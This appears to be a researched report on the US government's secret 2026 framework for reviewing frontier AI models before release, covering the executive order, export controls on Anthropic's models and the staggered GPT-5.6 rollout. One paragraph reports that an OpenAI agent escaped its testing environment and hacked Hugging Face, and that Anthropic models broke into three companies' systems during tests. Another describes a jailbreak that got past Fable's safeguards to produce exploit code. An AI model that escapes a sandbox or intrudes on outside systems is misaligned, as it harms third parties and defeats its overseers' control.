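# The White House decision to keep its August 2026 AI evaluation framework secret

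## The June 2026 executive order and what it made secret

In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, which sets the rules for AI companies to give the US government access to their most capable systems before release. Axios reported the decision on 4 August in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions. It said that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

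The framework came out of Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Trump's officials prepared the order after AI models became very good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find such flaws in software all over the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to a limited group that included big technology companies and banks. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's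 heavy hand*, so Anthropic could no longer contain the problem by restricting its own model.

The same skill can help a bank find and repair flaws in its own systems or help a criminal find them first and break in. When a developer releases a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, but repairs take time to write and install. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described it as a way for the government and selected partners to find and patch vulnerabilities before the public can use the model.

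Someone has to test models to know which ones call for this treatment. In a model evaluation, testers give an AI model tasks under controlled conditions and score the results to measure what it can do. For hacking, they might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and can then write code to exploit it. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring method, and a threshold is the score at which some consequence follows.

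Private dealings between AI companies and federal testers had a precedent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was already testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and in early May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements provided for no public transparency about the testing.

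### The order, provision by provision

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, is three pages long and has five sections. Section 1 sets out policy. Section 2 covers the defence of computer networks, mostly the government's own, and agencies have 30 days for most of its tasks. One task is to set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would help find and fix software flaws. The administration announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Under Section 4, the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

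In section 3 of the order, Trump assigned the framework to three departments: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks; CISA helps defend civilian ones. The departments had 60 days, until 1 August 2026 by the Congressional Research Service's count.

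Section 3 gives the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cyber policy, only a consulting role, but ONCD dealt with the companies from early on. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that ONCD had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on 19 May, two weeks before the signing. The order does not mention CAISI, though it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce.

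The three departments' first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Officials would use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls under the framework. The order does not define the term any other way. It mentions only cyber capabilities here, so a model that was dangerous in another area, such as biology, would not obviously qualify.

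The director of the NSA makes the decision, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), took it to cover the designation of models. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), pointed out that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving one official so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was fighting with. He gave the example of Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

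The second task was the framework itself, which the agencies were to design "with AI developers". It had to let developers do three things voluntarily: ask the government whether a model under development counted as covered, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would get the model early.

The order provides for up to 30 days of government access, or pre-release review, before the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Most accounts describe this as a period before public release, but partners have the model for some time before everyone else does, and the order sets no length for that stage. The time between the government's first access and general release could therefore be well over 30 days. It could also be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum and there is no minimum.

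Under the order, the partners' early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the text sets no criteria for choosing the partners. The Congressional Research Service gave critical infrastructure companies as an example of who might qualify. The order does not exclude a developer's competitors or foreign governments, or guarantee them a place.

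Government access was to come with "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. An unreleased model is valuable property, and a developer that hands one over will want to know which officials can access it, what they may do with it and how they will protect it from theft, including by insiders. These terms protect the model while the government has it and don't affect whether the public may read the framework.

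Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives this point its own line. The disclaimer limits only what officials can claim section 3 allows, and does not change any powers they hold under other laws. The order does not name a particular statute as the basis for the framework, an omission that later became part of a records lawsuit. Under section 5, nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government.

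The order sets out no next step if a review shows that a model is dangerous, and a developer that has taken part voluntarily remains free to release it. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, citing people familiar with the draft, that the order would put off this question, and the signed version did.

### Classified, unclassified and published

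Information is classified when an authorised official formally restricts it on national security grounds. People then need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it, and leaking it can be a crime. Other government information is unclassified, but not necessarily public. Agencies keep huge numbers of unclassified emails, drafts and internal instructions to themselves, and they may show an unclassified document to selected outsiders without releasing it to anyone else. They publish a document only when an official chooses to or a law or court requires it.

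Whether a document is classified matters most when someone requests it. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal agency records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption in the law applies. Classified information has its own exemption, but officials need a different one to withhold an unclassified document.

| Item | Secrecy status in the order | Provision for sharing or publication |
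|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarking process | Classified | Officials share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Set through the classified process | No separate provision |
| The framework | None given | None |
| Names of trusted partners | None given | None |

The threshold is the only item whose classification is unclear. The order places the word "classified" directly before "benchmarking process" and mentions the threshold later in the same sentence. Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, treated the threshold as classified too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which sued for the records, argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that only the benchmarking methodology was to be classified. The difference probably matters little in practice, since a threshold is hard to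 interpret without the test it belongs to.

The order does not explain why the test is secret, but there is a reasonable case for secrecy. A published list of hacking tasks would show foreign governments which techniques the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell which models the rules cover or check whether officials apply the threshold evenly. Cooley contrasted the arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

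Those arguments do not apply as easily to the framework, which concerns who hands over what, when and on which terms. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The order neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so the White House broke no term of the order by withholding it, and cannot cite the order as the reason. The word "publication" occurs twice in the order, once about AI models and once about who pays to print the order itself. An unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark implies that the framework was unclassified at the time,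 though the official did not say so directly. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports, from the government's own list, that by 30 October ONCD was withholding the framework under the national security exemption, among others.

### From the May drafts to the signed order

The administration considered stronger measures before it settled on a voluntary scheme. In early May, Axios cited a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release. By 8 May the administration was leaning toward this milder approach. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that would not require government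 approval for the most advanced models.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives attending. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already on their flights. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters, adding that the order might get in the way of the US lead over China.

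Unnamed sources gave competing explanations for the postponement. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Both explanations may be true, but Trump's own words fit the first better. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was not united against it.

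Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked copy of the unsigned draft. The draft was already voluntary and contained the disclaimer about licensing, word for word as Trump later signed it. But it allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while some companies wanted 14, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. A company that waits three months ships later than a rival that declines to take part. An industry source also told Axios there were questions about whether companies could still share a model during those months with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to get through the queue, and cited Chilson's observation that developers had released six models in one recent three-month span. The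 Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern about the signed order, that a review may be too short to find what is wrong with a model.

Trump signed the revised text on 2 June without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes from the May draft. The new text cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a minor win for the technology industry but thought that Sacks had "lost the war", because the fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory applied as much to the new text as to the old. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued the week before that the industry would be worse off without an order, because the government would then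 get its access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case.

The secrecy provisions did not change between the leaked draft and the signed order. The sentence creating the classified benchmark is identical in both, and neither mentions publishing the framework. At least one other draft exists, dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, and ONCD is withholding it as well.

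## June and July 2026: model reviews before there were written rules

Officials had until 1 August to write the framework, but AI companies kept releasing models. In the eight weeks before that deadline, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, persuaded OpenAI to withhold another from most customers, and decided which organisations could use the models early. Critics later judged the secrecy by these cases, all of which De Mooy (2026) cited on 5 August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

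### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests). Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

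At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

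That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

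The administration's explanation was that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the US was also worried Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

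Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, found this legal basis doubtful. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a person who prompts Fable receives an answer and not the model itself. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough answers, but the department's earlier rules don't count potential access to a technology as releasing it.

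The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was slightly less critical. It thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it called a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, among them Representative Sam Liccardo, raised similar questions in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and whether he had gone through the interagency process and public notice that the emerging-technology law calls for.

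In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that letters of this kind did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

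By then the dispute was over. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July. Spencer Fane counted 18 days offline, up to the lifting of the controls. De Mooy counted 19, which fits the date Fable came back.

Anthropic also made commitments, some new and some continuing earlier work. It promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with company engineers and computing power to help them. This is close to what the executive order asked developers to do voluntarily. Developers could still refuse a review, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if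 they did not follow the order's pathway.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 nearly ready while Anthropic's models were offline. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and that the reason for stepping in was its "Mythos-like" capability.

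This time the government made a request rather than issuing an order, and OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary. But OpenAI agreed less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so it had good reason to think that refusing might have serious consequences.

The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). It is unclear how much say officials had in choosing them. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds more like notification. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, relayed a description from the company that falls between the two, in which OpenAI supplied names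 and the government gave feedback.

In OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. That left it below "Cyber Critical", the most worrying category in OpenAI's safety policy. The government evidently had a lower threshold in mind but had not yet finished the process for setting one. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default".

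CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company.

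OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had received a green light from the government. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and made "many changes" as a result. The White House official was right that the executive order doesn't require permission, but OpenAI acted as if it were waiting for permission.

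Officials had settled two lists of early users by 26 June, the longer of them for Mythos. On the day OpenAI began its preview, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could restore the model to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. De Mooy probably meant this list when she wrote that roughly 100 organisations had access.

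Lutnick called these organisations "trusted partners", the executive order's term, although officials had not finished the framework for choosing them. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", roughly the danger of the model reaching people who should not have it, and that he was satisfied with the safeguards. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

He published no criteria for it, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for GPT-5.6 customers were also unclear. A hospital or bank outside the lists could not find out what would have qualified it. Neither could foreign governments and companies, and European officials said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

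The Mythos list should have lost its legal force on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls. But Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other domestic and foreign partners.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI tested both companies' work that month. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*, which draws on the Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, as one of those officials. The executive order did not require the pause.

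It is hard to say how much the public lost. The Standing gives a figure of more than 40 published evaluations but does not list them. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd cited two evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He valued them because they warned American businesses about security weaknesses and showed how Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never provided for public reports, so it might not have published much about their models anyway.

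Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's role and asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". More than two weeks after the Journal's story, he still referred to "reports" of an instruction and cited only the Journal. The only reported reason for the pause, that it was for the period of implementation, also comes from the Journal's unnamed sources.

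CAISI said nothing publicly about Fable's safeguards, so the public learned its opinion from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested them and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but a company has an incentive to pass on praise, and outsiders could not see which tests CAISI had run or what problems it had found.

### The July draft

The companies helped shape the permanent rules throughout this period. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order, which means the work began in April. OpenAI said in June that it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

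Government officials disagreed over who should be in charge. Sources told the Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) in mid-June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Although ONCD had only a consulting role under the executive order, it reportedly sent the draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

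On 29 July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the text was close to final, but that the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary remained unclear. The three companies sent back joint edits before the deadline, only one of which is known. According to a Politico report relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the companies argued that developers should be able to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

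In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. AI companies do this often, and waiting up to 30 days before each test would slow them down a great deal. The concession could also let a company release an unreviewed model to many users by calling it a test. Without seeing the wording, nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework limits the size of such tests.

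Axios also reported that the three companies had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on 4 August that AI firms including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had yet to see the framework's details. Both reports can be true if the companies saw the draft in July but not the finished text. In that case, they went into the 4 August White House briefing without knowing how many of their other edits had been kept.

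## 3 to 5 August 2026: the framework is finished and withheld

The framework was due on Saturday 1 August 2026. On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline" and that the White House was discussing next steps with industry. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios, policymakers and other observers had expected to see details, because the executive order classified the cyber benchmark but not the framework.

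CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation from a White House official that afternoon, again without details of the contents. Neither outlet named its official, and it may have been the same person. These statements were the public's only evidence that the agencies had finished on time.

It is also unclear how much they had finished. The order gave the three departments two tasks, the classified benchmark and the framework, and Axios's quotes from the official cover only the framework. Rozen (2026), in *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*, reported for Reuters that the administration had finalised the details of tests to measure models' hacking capabilities. This sounds more like the benchmark, but it is a paraphrase and may be a loose description of the framework. If the benchmark wasn't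 ready, companies had a procedure but not the test that determines which models it applies to.

The Information first reported the briefing that day. Five people told it that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large companies had been invited to send staff to the White House the next day to go over the finished framework. Another person said that ONCD would host the meeting and that the invitation mentioned next steps and an unspecified "related event". CNA's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the meeting but did not say who would attend. The White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to comment for *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews. A Meta spokesperson told Rozen that the company had been invited.

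The companies were in the news that week because their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic had then disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On the day of the briefing, Hugging Face published an analysis in which it counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July. A few hours after the briefing ended, OpenAI reported two more breaches. These disclosures gave people outside the companies an immediate reason to ask how the new rules covered testing.

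### The briefing on 4 August

Before the meeting on Tuesday, Semafor reported that Meta and the three companies that had edited the July draft had not yet seen details of the framework. The three had probably seen only the draft, not the final text. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), published on 9 September, supports this explanation, citing sources who said the White House presented a final copy at the August meeting, after industry had sent back marked-up changes.

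OpenAI may have known a little more than the other two, since a spokesperson told Rozen that Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss details of the voluntary tests. Meta may have known less, and its staff may have first seen any of the text at the briefing, because the reports name only the other three companies as editors of the draft.

Also before the meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what they called its "unpredictable approach" to advanced AI. They asked what standards officials used to judge a model a national security risk, which agencies decided, and what recourse companies had (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The document that officials were about to show the companies may have contained some of the answers.

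Reporters learned who attended the meetings mostly from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) added Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies", which it did not name. Axios described the meetings as staff-level, so the chief executives probably did not attend.

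The reports disagree about how many companies took part. Semafor reported a handful, and a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, put the number at more than ten. Axios referred to "meetings" in the plural, so officials may have briefed companies in separate groups, which would explain the difference. Either way, the companies were a small part of the industry, although the official had told Axios the day before that the administration was engaging "many more" partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

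The reports do not name any company that officials passed over. The published lists of attendees do not include xAI, which had signed a testing agreement with the Commerce Department in May, or Reflection AI, which ONCD had reportedly briefed on its plans that same month. None of the lists is complete, so either company could still have been there. Sources for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) thought that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, which might be why officials did not invite them.

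Governments and researchers outside the process were also uncertain about the framework. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, so Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom about the framework. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply, which leaves open the possibility that US officials had told either of them something in private.

Axios reported in September that officials showed attendees the document but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies afterwards had to rely more or less on memory. Their lawyers could not compare the final wording with the edits they had sent in July, and engineers preparing a model for review could not look up what the government wanted. The restriction also makes the leaks less reliable, since the people who described the final text to reporters were probably recalling a document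 they had seen only briefly.

Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but did not identify a source. Campus Technology reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The executive order lets a developer choose whether to submit a model, so a company could accept the framework in the meeting and still decline to submit its next model.

### How the decision became public

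The White House had avoided the question of publication until the briefing. That day, Axios reported from its three sources that there was no plan to release the text, which left some room for a change of mind. Semafor's report on 5 August was more definite. It cited people familiar with the meeting who said officials had told the companies directly that the government would not release the framework.

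Forlini also reported the decision on the evening of 4 August, and so did Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* the next day, citing unnamed sources. Four outlets had now reported it in about a day, but their reports may not be independent, because the sources all seem to have known about the same briefing and some may have talked to more than one reporter.

Gao went further and wrote that the White House had confirmed that only the companies at the meeting would get the details. But Gao did not name or quote a source for this, and the White House had declined to comment to Axios. It seems more likely that Gao was restating what the American outlets had heard from unnamed sources.

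Later events support the original report. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and by the end of October ONCD was formally withholding it in the records lawsuit.

It was less clear whether the text was final. Forlini called it the "current draft" and was unsure whether officials were still working on it. But the White House official had called it complete, The Information's sources had described a completed version, and Axios referred in September to a "final copy". Officials had most likely finished a version by the deadline and expected to revise it.

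The decision risked reducing participation in the scheme. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process. The government relied on developers to come forward, so it had an interest in making sure they knew how.

### The reasons for withholding it

In the coverage from these three days, no named official gives a reason for withholding the framework. The White House also left open several questions beyond those Axios raised on 3 August.

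| Date | Outlet | What the outlet could not establish | White House response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Reuters (Rozen) | How officials would report test results, which metrics they used, and whether any of it would be public | No immediate details |
| 3 August | CNA | Who would attend the briefing | The official did not specify |
| 4 August, before the briefing | Semafor | Whether the White House would publish the framework | No comment |
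| 4 August, after the briefing began | Axios | An official account of the decision not to publish | Declined to comment |
| 5 August | Semafor | Why the framework would stay private, and what the promised event was | No response |

On 3 August, a day before the decision became public, an official told Axios that the government need not "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. This is the closest thing to an official reason for withholding the text. It explains why the White House felt free to do so, but doesn't give a motive.

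Mitchell reported two other explanations, national security and the "evolving nature of the document". Mitchell wrote only that these "have been given as defenses of the secrecy", so they could have come from officials, people at the companies or outside supporters. Elsewhere in the article, sources used the second explanation to answer a different criticism. When some people in the industry complained that the briefing gave them little guidance, others replied that the framework would change as the technology developed, which is a reason for the text to be vague but not obviously a reason to keep it secret.

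The national security argument is strongest for any passages on how the government stores unreleased models and who can access them, because a thief could use that information. But officials could have redacted those passages and published the rest, as agencies often do when they release records under FOIA.

Expected changes seem a weaker reason to withhold the framework. Governments regularly publish documents that they expect to revise. NIST, which had a consulting role in this framework, published its widely used Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and has since issued two new versions. If the framework changes often, companies also have more need to check the current text. The explanation is also slightly at odds with the official's statement that the framework was complete, though a complete document can still be revised.

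Forlini also suggested that the administration might not have wanted input from outside researchers and experts, but offered this as one of several possible motives and had no source for it.

The companies may have heard more than the public did. Semafor's sources described what officials had decided but did not explain why. A White House official gave no explanation either in Axios's 9 September report, saying only that the White House was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

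### The promised public event

Semafor's sources also said that officials had promised the companies a public event later in August to promote the framework. Semafor found this ironic, since the audience would not be able to read the document. According to Forlini, however, the attendees raised the idea of a future event, perhaps to continue the discussion.

The invitations support Semafor's version. The Information and Semafor reported before the briefing that the invitations mentioned a related event, so officials had an event in mind before any attendee could have suggested one.

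The event does not appear to have happened. Axios' September report covers the July draft, the August briefing and the continuing implementation work, but mentions no public launch.

On 29 September, Trump met AI company leaders at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, named the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the results. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to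 voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

This separate agreement covered how companies check themselves, not government access to models before release. Trump posted its text on his social media site, Truth Social, that evening. The framework, by then almost two months old, was still private.

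## August and September 2026: what leaked about the contents

Reporters began to learn what was in the framework soon after the White House briefing on 4 August, always from unnamed sources. Axios published the fullest account and described its sources as "briefed on" the meetings, so some may not have attended. The news reports paraphrase the framework without quoting it.

Official documents have added very little. In September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Officials had redacted almost everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026). The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses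 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents.

The government's earlier dealings with the companies are indirect evidence of what the framework contains. Before the briefing, Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, such as those of Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6.

### Which models the framework covers

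The Congressional Research Service had expected the agencies to define a "covered frontier model" by 1 August. According to Axios's sources, the framework defines it as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use it only as a service. It is easy to check whether a model is closed, but not whether it meets the other two conditions, which the framework does not clearly define. Nolan heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing, so two outlets support this part of the account.

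"State of the art" could mean the best model overall or the best at one dangerous task. In July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, Forlini reported. Judging by its name, it specialises in cybersecurity. Such a model might be the best at finding software flaws but worse than several rivals at most other tasks. A model could also lead the field when its training ends but be slightly behind a competitor's by the time it is ready for release.

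"National security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the executive order, and could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons but does badly on a hacking benchmark. But officials may not have meant to widen the scope. Campus Technology described the framework as applying to models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes a plan for vetting cybersecurity risks.

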